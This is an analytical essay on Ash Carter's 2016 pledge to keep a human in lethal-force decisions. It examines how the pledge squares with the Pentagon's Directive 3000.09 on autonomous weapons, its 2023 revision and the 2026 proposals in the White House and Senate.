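# Ash Carter's pledge to keep a human in decisions to use lethal force

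## Ash Carter and the 2012 rule on autonomous weapons

On 28 October 2016 Ash Carter, then US Secretary of Defense, promised that "we will always have a human being in decision-making" about using force. He was speaking about autonomy in American weapons, meaning their ability to carry out tasks without human input. The promise appears in *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"* (2016), a speech at a Washington think tank, where Carter said he was repeating it "yet again, since it keeps coming up". Four years earlier he had signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's written policy on autonomous weapons, which allowed, under conditions, weapons that pick their own targets. A listener could easily take the promise to mean that the US would never field such weapons. Whether it went further than the policy or only put it in plainer words depends a good deal on what the policy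 contained in 2012.

The subject kept coming up partly because of the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon programme to regain a military edge over Russia and China through new technology and new ways of organising and fighting with it. In April 2016, Carter's deputy, Robert Work, told an audience in Brussels that the programme's "technological sauce" would be advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy, and that "killer robots" usually came up whenever officials talked about this (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*).

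### Carter's part in the directive

Carter, a theoretical physicist with an Oxford doctorate, held three senior Pentagon posts under President Obama. The Department of Defense's official biography, *Ashton B. Carter*, gives the dates. From 2009 to 2011 he ran acquisition, technology and logistics, the office that oversees the development and purchase of weapons. He was Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, from October 2011 to December 2013, and signed Directive 3000.09 in that post on 21 November 2012. He served as Secretary from 17 February 2015 to 19 January 2017. Under the directive, the holder of his former acquisition post is one of three officials who must approve the more autonomous weapons, and the Deputy Secretary can waive most of the conditions for approval.

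Carter (2022) later explained the thinking behind the directive in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. He described imagining himself in front of the cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, with no better explanation than "the machine did it", an answer he thought immoral. He was recalling this ten years later, and memory can make past reasoning seem neater than it was, but his account fits the purpose stated at the start of the directive. That purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that damage people or objects the operators never meant to target. The concern is with accidents and who answers for them. The directive contains no general answer to the separate question of whether a machine that works perfectly should choose whom to kill.

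That summer the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive appeared. Two days before Carter signed, the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published a report calling for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) credited the Pentagon with the first policy announcement on such weapons by any country, but found many problems with the policy.

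### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate these weapons usually describe the human's role by its relation to a "loop", the sequence in which a weapon system finds, selects and attacks a target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives examples of each kind of role. Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the directive's revision.

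With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. For example, a fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft on radar, decides to attack it and launches a homing missile. The missile steers itself and the pilot may be unable to call it back, but a person chose the target.

With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Aegis air-defence system on American warships can work this way, because a barrage of missiles may arrive faster than a crew could approve each shot. However, the crew may be too slow to prevent a mistaken shot and able only to prevent the next one.

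With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can monitor it or step in. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. The person who launched it knows what kind of target it will hit but not which one. Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering weapon of this type in operation in 2015.

Carter's October 2016 statement does not mention a "loop". Read strictly, a human being "in decision-making about the use of force" sounds like the pilot, but a looser reading also covers the Harpy, since somebody decided to launch it. The directive also deliberately avoids mentioning a loop. Carter wrote in 2022 that a "man in the loop" formula would have been "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", because the machine is meant to work faster than people can, often without communicating with them.

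### What counted as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Aegis in its automatic mode and the Harpy therefore both count as autonomous, even though a crew supervises Aegis. In much of the public debate, people use the word only for weapons like the Harpy, so they misunderstand each other.

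A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The system may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on them. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

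Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on its hardware and partly on how people use it. If a crew fired one of those missiles into a stretch of sea to see what it might find, they would be using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one. Scharre and Horowitz similarly advise looking at the doctrine and procedures for a weapon as well as its technical specifications. The definition also makes no reference to artificial intelligence or to how clever the machine is. The terms are still debated, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update rather than an overhaul.

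The directive excluded mines, cyber weapons and unarmed drones, among other things. It applied only to the Defense Department and, as Human Rights Watch noted, left out the Central Intelligence Agency, which was running its own drone strikes. When Carter later said "we", he was speaking for the department he ran.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every weapon it covers, autonomous or semi-autonomous, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the closest the Department of Defense text comes to Carter's pledge, but it is much looser. It is a requirement about design, so it concerns what the weapon allows people to do. Because it names commanders as well as operators, the judgment could come from an officer who orders a mission hours before any weapon finds a target. The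 glossary defines "operator" and "regression testing" but not the crucial terms, "human judgment" and the levels of it that would be appropriate.

Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons, each acting on its own, could meet the standard. Nothing in the directive settles this. The group accepted that a concrete definition was hard to write at that stage, but thought the Pentagon would have to produce one if it kept adding autonomy. In the 2022 essay, Carter defended the language, saying the drafters chose it to point towards more practical forms of judgment than a person in the circuit.

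The rule also contains firmer requirements than this phrase. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request more human input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and switch its functions on and off. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. An engineer could check most of these requirements. They would make an autonomous weapon more predictable, and so make the decision to use it better informed, without requiring a person's involvement in each attack.

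### Uses that needed no special approval

The directive then describes three uses that could go through the department's ordinary procedures for acquiring weapons.

The rule allowed semi-autonomous weapons to apply any kind of force, including lethal force. If an unmanned craft carrying such a weapon lost contact with its base, the weapon was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

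Human-supervised autonomous weapons could select and attack targets to defend a base or a vehicle with people in it against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number, but they could not select human beings as targets. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980, is the kind of weapon the department had in mind. A person normally controls it, but when more threats approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) cites it as an autonomous weapon that needs no additional review because it is purely defensive. Horowitz adds that it still involves human judgment, both from the commander, who authorises its use, and from the operator, who switches it to automatic.

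The 2012 rule allowed unsupervised autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, and only against equipment.

The permission for defensive weapons covers some that can kill people. The Phalanx, for example, can fire at aircraft as well as missiles. On a plain reading, the exclusion of humans as targets stops a weapon from singling out a person, but not from shooting down a piloted plane that is attacking a ship. A machine could thus select a plane as its target and kill the people inside, under a sailor's supervision, and the weapon would have needed only ordinary approval.

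### Senior review and the waiver

A weapon for any use beyond those three needed approval from three senior officials: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. They had to approve it twice, before formal development began and again before the armed forces received it.

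At the earlier stage, the three officials had to make sure that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment and reduced the risk of failures and of losing control of the weapon, that plans for realistic testing existed, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they had to make sure that the weapon's capabilities, controls and crew training demonstrably let people exercise that judgment, that tests had assessed its performance, and that the lawyers had finished their review.

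In cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase the department also left undefined, the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the requirements of the review, except the legal one. As worded, the waiver also covers the checks on human judgment, which are among those requirements. It does not mention the general standard, which is in a different part of the directive. A weapon rushed into service would therefore still have had to allow for appropriate human judgment, but nobody would have had to verify beforehand that it did.

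### Was it a ban?

Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers, to last up to ten years. This is partly right, because a weapon that needs approval from three very senior officials, twice, is effectively banned until they grant it. But the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons to use lethal force. It lists the weapons that can go through the ordinary approval process and requires senior review for the rest, including, in principle, a weapon that selects people as targets. The ten years came from a routine clause under which the whole directive, including the senior review requirement, would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it.

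From early on, readers thought the directive was stricter than it was. ICRAC, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots, complained in *US killer robot policy* that people had widely mistaken the directive for a cautious one, and that one account took it as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills a human. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports, in its *Defense Primer* (2026), that American policy prohibited lethal autonomous weapons.

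The policy Carter had signed in 2012 stayed in force, unchanged, throughout his two years of public assurances as Secretary. The Department of Defense first amended it in May 2017, four months after he left office, and described the change as an administrative update of titles and references. The department issued a full revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023.

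## What Carter said in office

Carter's known promises about humans and the use of force all date from between mid-September and mid-November 2016, near the end of his term. He may have made others, since by October he was already repeating himself "yet again". But he did not include the promise in every speech. That June, in his prepared *Remarks by Secretary Carter at the Defense One Tech Summit*, he listed robotics and autonomy among the department's investments without making the promise. In late 2016 he reworked the October speech into an essay, *The Pentagon Must Think Outside of Its Five-Sided Box*. He kept the list of technologies that had led up to the promise, but left out the promise itself and went on to the research budget.

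### "Never be true autonomy"

On 15 September 2016 Carter was flying back to Washington after courting technology companies in Austin and San Francisco. He told two reporters on the plane that the Pentagon was investing heavily in autonomy but had to use it within legal and ethical limits. "Certainly whenever it comes to the application of force", he said, "there will never be true autonomy, because there'll be human beings".

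Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* prints the quotation with three extra words, "(in the loop)", in brackets that mark them as the reporters' addition. The added words make Carter seem to guarantee that a person will approve each shot. His own words guarantee only that people will be there, and they could be approving shots, watching a screen or writing the orders the day before. The reporters may have guessed his meaning correctly, though the rest of the interview suggests more strongly that he meant people writing the orders.

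"True autonomy" is also ambiguous. If Carter meant autonomy as the directive defines it, his "never" was already false, because Aegis had had an automatic mode for thirty years. He had signed that definition himself, so he probably meant something else, perhaps a machine that sets its own aims. That December, Work ruled out something similar when he assured an audience that machines would not decide they disliked their orders and attack something else. A promise never to field such a machine would have constrained the Pentagon very little, since nobody there was proposing to build one.

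### The objection about speed

The Breaking Defense reporter asked whether Carter's position amounted to unilateral disarmament. The argument, which the article takes from an essay by Andrew Hill, a professor at the Army War College, and Joseph Brecher, a retired colonel, is a prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps no country wants independent killer robots. But if a robot that waits for a person's approval loses to one that doesn't, each side has a reason to remove the person whatever the other side does, and both end up with weapons that neither wanted.

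Frank Kendall had been making a similar argument inside the Pentagon. He had succeeded Carter as head of acquisition, so weapons with more autonomy needed his approval. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) recounts that he told an Army conference that August about an experimental Israeli tank. It could detect incoming fire, turn its turret and aim, but a soldier had to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. He argued that others would do it, and that the US would be at a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

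Kendall worried about human reaction time. He also thought that an enemy who cared less about killing civilians would decide faster, because it would have less to check. Work believed that people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall accepted that this might be true, but did not know for how long.

A Pentagon spokesman quickly explained that Kendall had not suggested changing the department's policies or values. In a speech that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations* reports, Kendall fully supported American restraint in protecting innocent people and added, "I'm not sure that others will." Ten years later, out of office, he was blunter, telling a roundtable in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", provided that the military can be confident that it really is better (Military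 Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026)).

Kendall wrongly told the Army conference that American policy required "meaningful human control over lethal systems". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Meaningful human control is a rival standard that campaigners and some governments favoured at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Kendall then wondered aloud whether a missile that searches a few hundred square metres for an armoured vehicle and attacks it without further human approval was under meaningful human control, and he left the question open. If an official who had to approve such weapons could misstate the standard and be unsure what met it, a member of the public listening to Carter had little chance of knowing what the promise covered.

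### A machine as a subordinate

Carter answered the reporter by comparing the machine to a subordinate. He said that whether you send a lower command, a piloted aircraft or "an autonomous system" to use force, you want it to "use the information on site to have ...". He said control comes from the orders and instructions you give beforehand, which keep everything within the laws of armed conflict and American military doctrine.

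Carter's comparison answers the objection about speed, but only if no human is in the loop when the weapon fires. A squadron sent to attack an armoured column does not radio headquarters before each bomb. A machine under the same kind of orders would lose no time to a rival's machine, because it would not wait for anyone. If using "the information on site" includes choosing what to hit, which is the natural reading, Carter was describing what the directive calls an autonomous weapon. If he meant that a person would approve each shot, the comparison does not address the delay.

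Kendall's other worry applies in either case, because an American machine would still be required to spare civilians and an enemy's might not be. Carter seems to have accepted that disadvantage. He told the reporters that there would always be human judgment and discretion, whatever the mix of manned and unmanned systems, and called this "both necessary and appropriate".

The comparison also has a weakness. Orders to a human unit can be short because the people who receive them fill in the gaps. They can notice that the trucks in a convoy are carrying refugees, question the order, refuse it, and stand trial if they get it badly wrong. A machine has only what its designers and commanders thought to put in, and it makes mistakes that no person would. Kendall's own example was an image-analysis program that mistook a baby with a toothbrush for a boy with a baseball bat.

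General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, made the best case on Carter's side when he replied to Kendall at the conference. He pointed out that an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the barrel, and the gunner can do nothing if a school bus drives into its path. Armies deal with this by working out beforehand where civilians are likely to be and how often a weapon misses, and by writing rules of engagement to match. Perkins thought they could do the same for weapons with ten times the autonomy. He may be right about the process, but a shell lands quickly and near where someone aimed it. When a machine searches for hours, the planners' assumptions have much longer to go out of date.

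Carter also argued that the worry was mostly premature. People tend to imagine autonomous systems using lethal force, he said, but in the near and middle term the systems were more likely to scan networks for vulnerabilities and check incoming traffic, which cyber analysts were doing by hand. He stressed electronic warfare too, the contest over radio and radar signals. He was predicting which uses would come first, and he set no limit on later ones. His forecast also left out missile defence, where American machines could already choose and shoot at targets.

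### Two versions of one sentence

On 28 October, six weeks after the flight, Carter spoke at a day-long conference on the Third Offset Strategy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This time he made the promise without a reporter asking. He gave it one sentence of a long speech, after listing nine fields of research that ended with autonomy, artificial intelligence and machine learning, and before turning to the $72 billion research budget.

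In the transcript, Carter promises "a human being in decision-making about the use of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited* gives the promise as "a human being in charge of the decision about the use of force" and calls it "a clear doctrine".

Decision-making is a process that involves many people, including the lawyer who clears a list of targets, the general who sets the rules of engagement, and the operator who launches the weapon. The involvement of any one of them would satisfy the transcript's version of the pledge. It is hard to think of a weapon that would break that version, except one that starts a war by itself.

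Being "in charge" requires authority as well as a part in the process, and "the decision" suggests that each use of force involves one identifiable choice that a person controls. The fighter pilot with a homing missile satisfies both versions. A crew watching Aegis on automatic has a part in the decision-making but is hardly in charge of each shot, so the magazine's wording, taken strictly, would have required the Navy to give up a defence in place since the 1980s. The wording would allow Aegis if "the decision" meant the captain's order to switch to automatic, but the firmer promise would then mean nearly the same as the looser one.

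The transcript is better evidence than the magazine report. It is headed "As Delivered", so it should record what Carter actually said, while the magazine covered his remarks in two sentences at the end of a short news item.

In the third statement, Carter said, "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved" when the military uses force. He almost certainly said this on 14 November 2016. *The Need for a Human in the Loop*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, places the remark at an event run by *The Atlantic* in Washington on a Monday. Cronk (2016), in the Pentagon news report *Carter*, describes Carter in conversation with *The Atlantic*'s editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, at a forum in Washington on Monday 14 November, but does not mention autonomy. Neither account includes the question that prompted the remark.

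This is a prediction about public opinion, and "involved" is even looser than "in decision-making". The timing may explain some of the change. Donald Trump had won the presidential election six days earlier, and Carter could expect to leave office in January, so he was in a poor position to make promises for the department.

On all three occasions, the press made Carter sound firmer than his recorded words did. In September, the phrase "in the loop" was Breaking Defense's, and in October, Air & Space Forces Magazine was the one to describe the human as "in charge". In November, the same magazine reported that Carter had ruled out letting artificial intelligence decide when to take "kinetic steps", meaning physical force, but this was its paraphrase, and the words it quoted from him were much milder. Carter could have corrected the impression by mentioning the weapons that the directive allowed,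 but none of the three statements includes an exception for them.

### Selva's bright line

General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's second-ranking officer, had been raising the subject since January 2016. He called it the "Terminator Conundrum", after the killer robot in the films. What happens, he asked an audience in Washington, when a machine that can "inflict mortal harm" runs on artificial intelligence? (The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported the talk.)

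On 25 August, Selva said at CSIS that the department spent a great deal of time working out whether its new tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy". The Pentagon's news report, by Garamone (2017), quotes him calling this "a fairly bright line that we are not willing to cross". In the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'*, the line is "very bright", though the US might get "dangerously close" to it. He may have described the line both ways. According to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), Selva was sure that "there will be violators" of international rules, but he still wanted them because without agreed limits nobody could tell who was moving towards such a weapon.

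Selva doesn't allow an exception in any of these reports. But his test is about responsibility, and a commander who sends out a machine with a list of targets is still responsible for what it hits, so the line may allow more than it seems to. In July 2017, six months after Carter left, Selva told senators that he favored "keeping that restriction" because "we take our values to war". He called it a restriction, though it was a requirement for special approval. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) reports that he also found Kendall's argument about speed "very compelling".

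### Work's exceptions

Work, as Deputy Secretary, was the most exact of the four, and he became more exact as the year went on. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said at a *Washington Post* event on 30 March 2016, according to a report in NZ Herald. He allowed an exception for things that move faster than people can react, "like cyber or electronic warfare". The objection about speed also bothered him, and in May he asked how the US would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" turned out to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*).

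By 5 December, Work had added missile defence to the exceptions, according to the transcript of Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). With sixty missiles coming in at two or three times the speed of sound, he said, a crew hits "the I believe button" and lets Aegis fight. He described this as tightly prescribed and purely defensive, and said a human would make any "offensive decision to engage lethally". In March he had ruled out handing over any "lethal" authority, which left no obvious room for a system that can shoot down piloted aircraft. Restricting the commitment to "offensive" decisions allowed for such a system.

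Sydney Freedberg of Breaking Defense then asked about a problem that none of the promises address. If a computer presents the options and is systematically wrong, a human who has learned to trust it may approve the mistake, just as people follow their satellite navigation into lakes. Work agreed that the department was debating this "all the time". He proposed picking commanders who would consider the machine's advice and then use their own experience. He said you might as well "go automatic" if commanders simply followed the computer.

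Work then told a story from the Pacific war. Before setting out to find the Japanese fleet near Saipan, the air group commander of the carrier *Lexington* told his pilots to attack a carrier if they saw one, and otherwise a battleship, a heavy cruiser, a destroyer or a support ship, in that order. "That's exactly what we'll tell autonomous machines," Work said. He said a human would designate the targets and set the priorities, and the military would trust "the autonomous weapon system" to do the rest.

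This is Carter's subordinate again, in more detail. A person chooses the kinds of ship and ranks them, and the machine finds a particular ship and attacks it. Work himself called the weapon autonomous, and it looks much more like the Israeli Harpy than like a semi-autonomous weapon. One could still argue that "any carrier you find" is a specific group of targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the directive. The attack would also be offensive, and lethal to the crew. Minutes earlier, Work had said that a human would make every decision of that sort. The two statements are consistent only if writing the list counts as making the decision. "We do that today," he told the audience, "and no one should have any fear of that."

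## What the pledge meant in practice

In Work's story about the *Lexington*, the human decision comes before the pilots take off. Most people who heard Carter's promise probably imagined a later decision, with someone looking at a target and approving or rejecting the strike. "A human being will always be involved" is vague enough to cover both.

The pledge could mean that a person approves each attack before it happens (a human "in the loop"). It could also mean that a person supervises a weapon that attacks by itself and stops it if something goes wrong (a human "on the loop"). Or people could do their part entirely beforehand by designing and testing the weapon, limiting where they will use it and against what, and ordering it into action, after which nobody would need to watch it.

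Two examples from missile warfare show that these three versions of the promise do not rank neatly from approval as the strictest to prior orders as the weakest.

### A homing missile

Carter argued in 2022 that autonomy in war is not new, citing the guided anti-aircraft missile. A camera or radar in the missile's nose guides it, either for the whole flight or for the final, lethal part. Onboard computers work out where to steer, using software that engineers designed and tested years earlier.

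Suppose a pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and fires a missile at it. A person has approved this attack on this target seconds before it began, and the missile usually hits that target. But the pilot's part in the decision ends at launch. If the enemy then drops decoy flares, or a second plane crosses the seeker's field of view, software determines which object the missile follows, using rules written long before the pilot took off.

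Supervision is harder because the pilot cannot recall many missiles of this kind after launch, and so may see a mistake unfold without being able to stop it. An ordinary weapon therefore passes the test that sounds strictest but fails the milder test of supervision. It easily passes the test of prior orders, since people designed it, wrote the rules for its use and sent the pilot out with it.

### A salvo against a ship

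If the sixty incoming missiles that Work described flew at two and a half times the speed of sound, they would cover roughly 850 metres a second. If they came in low, the curve of the earth might hide them from the ship's radar until they were about 25 kilometres away, or about thirty seconds from arriving. A sailor approving shots one at a time would have half a second for each, and that leaves no time for the ship's own missiles to reach them.

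So nobody can approve each shot. The captain can approve the defence as a whole by switching it to automatic, but makes that one decision for the whole battle without knowing exactly what will fly into it.

Supervision works better, up to a point, because a sailor can shut the system off if it targets a friendly aircraft or keeps firing after the danger has passed. But the sailor needs time to notice and understand the error, and the system may have launched several interceptors by then. The most important decisions came earlier. Engineers chose which speeds, heights and headings would count as a threat, perhaps ten years before, and the captain judged the sky clear enough of other traffic to trust their choices.

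The only human involvement common to both cases is orders given in advance. A pledge that a person would approve every use of lethal force would rule out the ship's automatic defence, and a pledge that a person would supervise every use would rule out missiles that air forces have used for decades.

A more generous interpretation is that every weapon must have either human approval or human supervision. Both examples would meet this standard. The Israeli Harpy would not, because the person who launches it does not choose which radar it attacks and cannot call it back. This would have been a real limit and a sensible one to announce, but Carter's own explanations suggest that he meant something looser.

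### What Carter said afterwards

In the 2022 essay, Carter recalled that people often asked him when he was Secretary of Defense whether there would be autonomous lethal weapons. He answered that the department "would not deploy or use truly autonomous systems" to apply lethal force. On the next page, he rejected the "man in the loop" and wrote that the department would instead insist on human judgment "built into" its weapons.

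Carter's essay is mostly about the judgment people exercise while designing a weapon, and it hardly discusses the operator who decides whether to fire. He wanted several equally qualified people to check the design of an AI system, as is done with nuclear weapons. Any repair or movement of a bomb requires two people rated in the same specialty, and even Carter, as Secretary, was not allowed to be alone with one. As a warning, he cited the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after its designers abandoned a rule that the flight controls must take readings from two sensors. He wanted auditors to ask where a system's training data came from, who had labelled it, and which situations were missing from it. He also suggested that a second AI could do part of the checking by running the first through huge numbers of trials and looking for odd results.

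The imagined press conference supports the same interpretation. Carter found blaming the machine immoral because nobody took responsibility. An operator who had approved the strike could take responsibility, but so could a commander who said that he had ordered the weapon's use, knew how often it made mistakes, and would answer for this one. Carter seems to have thought the commander's taking responsibility was enough, since he wrote that "occasional tragic outcomes are defensible" if people had applied his safeguards with care.

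Carter saw, but did not really solve, the problem of who is responsible when bystanders die even though everyone was careful. He conceded that people usually cannot retrace the steps by which an AI system reached a conclusion. He also thought it unreasonable to blame the last supplier or the user, unless they had been negligent, for software that many engineers had written over many years. The official who has to explain the deaths can describe the tests, which is much better than blaming the machine, but may still have no person to name. Carter replied that courts and product warranties have long worked with a standard of "good enough". That standard helps to decide whether the error was excusable, but does less to show whose error it was.

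Carter's own experience may have made it seem natural to place the human decision in prior orders. Near the end of the essay, he lists what he had authorised as Secretary: raids, hostage rescues, the campaign against the Islamic State, and war plans for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He wrote that all of it required "grave moral judgments". He made those judgments as the person approving operations, while other people decided on most of the individual shots.

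### The conflict with the directive

Carter stated the pledge most starkly in an undated GZERO Media clip, *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*. He said that, the way the directive reads, "there will not be weapons that are autonomous".

The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, contrary to Carter's description. He may have remembered the rule's purpose better than its text. In the essay he at least wrote "truly autonomous", which is open to interpretation. In the clip he used no such qualifier, and he was telling his audience what a specific document contained. He was also wrong about the directive's history. He wrote in the essay that the department had reissued and refined the guidance "several times", but it had made only one administrative change since 2012.

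Carter was arguably consistent. In the clip, his next sentence is that there will always be "a human being involved in decision making". Read together, the two sentences suggest that he used "autonomous" to mean a weapon that goes to war without any human deciding to send it. Aegis and the Harpy are not autonomous in that sense, and no weapon that complied with the directive could be, because the directive requires every design to leave room for human judgment. On this reading, the pledge and the policy would agree completely. It would also explain how Carter, a physicist, could write within a page that the Pentagon would never use truly autonomous weapons and that the whole point of the machine is to operate without communicating with people.

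This is probably what he meant. It makes him consistent, but the promise then excludes almost nothing. To understand him this way, listeners would also have to know that Carter was not using the word as his own directive defines it, and he never told them.

One could also defend Carter by pointing to what the Pentagon did. Perhaps the directive allowed such weapons in principle but nobody was approving them, so "no" was an honest answer to the question people were really asking.

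### The record of senior review

The record up to 2019 gives this defence some support. The Pentagon stated that year that no weapon had yet required senior review. Its statement covered seven years, including Carter's whole term as Secretary. In 2016 he could truthfully have said that the department was not approving machines that hunt people on their own.

The reason nobody had needed the review is less clear. The technology may not have been ready. Commanders may not have wanted such weapons, or developers may have avoided designs that would require the review, in which case the directive was working much like the moratorium that Human Rights Watch had described. The exemptions may also have been wide enough to cover everything the armed forces wanted. The 2019 statement is consistent with all of these explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. For example, if the technology was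 not ready, that obstacle will last only until it is.

The statement also depends on how the Pentagon classifies its own weapons. If the department put a borderline weapon in an exempt category, the weapon would never appear in the record as one that needed review.

Congress has since demanded to be told when the department waives the review. Under the 2012 rule, the Deputy Secretary could grant a waiver without telling anyone outside the department. But the notice does not prevent a waiver, and it does not cover weapons that the department has classified as exempt from review.

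### The 2023 revision

Carter died in October 2022. Three months later, on 25 January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of his directive.

The revision was longer than the old rule, though not much stricter. Breaking Defense counted 24 pages, up from 15, and reported that the additions included paragraphs of ethical principles that new weapons must follow, a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials have to work through, and an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to oversee the process. Experts and advocates of the technology told the magazine that these additions would help people who wanted to build autonomous weapons, because they could now see what an approval involved. If confusion about the process had been keeping developers away, the revision made the rule less restrictive in that respect.

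Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 introduction to the subject, was by then running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. According to Breaking Defense (2023), he told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An official responsible for the policy was saying nearly the opposite of what Carter says in the GZERO clip, though both men regarded the rule as essentially the same.

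The new Department of Defense text kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still did not define it. It also kept the exemption for defence against a salvo, and made explicit that it applies only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The exemption had covered only the defence of bases and crewed vehicles, and the new text extended it to supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels.

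This means the sailor in the salvo example no longer has to be on the ship. With ordinary approval, a robot boat can now carry a weapon that selects and fires at incoming threats, as long as an operator elsewhere supervises it. The original exemption was made because people aboard would die if the defence was too slow, but for a robot boat the reason is the cost of the boat. The supervision also depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam.

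### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. The stated reason, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, was to keep pace with rapidly changing technology. The deadline for the update was 3 September. In late July Tan described the update as still pending, and as of early December the department does not appear to have announced a new version. It could have issued one without announcing it, but the 2023 text remains the public rule until a new one appears.

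CSIS analysts want the definition changed so that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right, whatever fires the shot. If a program sorts through thousands of images, proposes a building and recommends a time and an ordinary bomb, an officer who clicks to accept has approved the attack, even though the software made most of the decisions. The directive's definitions depend on whether a human operator selected the target, and that click may satisfy them. Tan would keep the existing structure, but complains that people routinely confuse its categories and doubts that they are fine enough for new platforms and different kinds of target.

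Meanwhile, the question of who may set limits had come to involve suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons, the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### The Senate's version of human judgment

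A directive binds the department only until its leaders change it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the human role into law in its draft of the annual defence bill. The text draws mainly on a proposal by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, along with others. These include much of *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, which Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced on 4 June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to make sure humans keep authority over lethal force.

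The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would write the existing review process into law. Its wording on human judgment is firmer than that of the directive, which requires a design that *allows* commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" that judgment.

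The draft also partly explains what the judgment consists of. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also need enough data from the system to follow what is happening. This is close to a requirement for supervision, which Carter never promised. A ship's automatic defence could meet it, but a Harpy would need a radio link and a way to call it off. Some homing missiles might even fail a strict reading, if the law covered them. The draft would also require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which is much nearer to Carter's concern at the imagined press conference.

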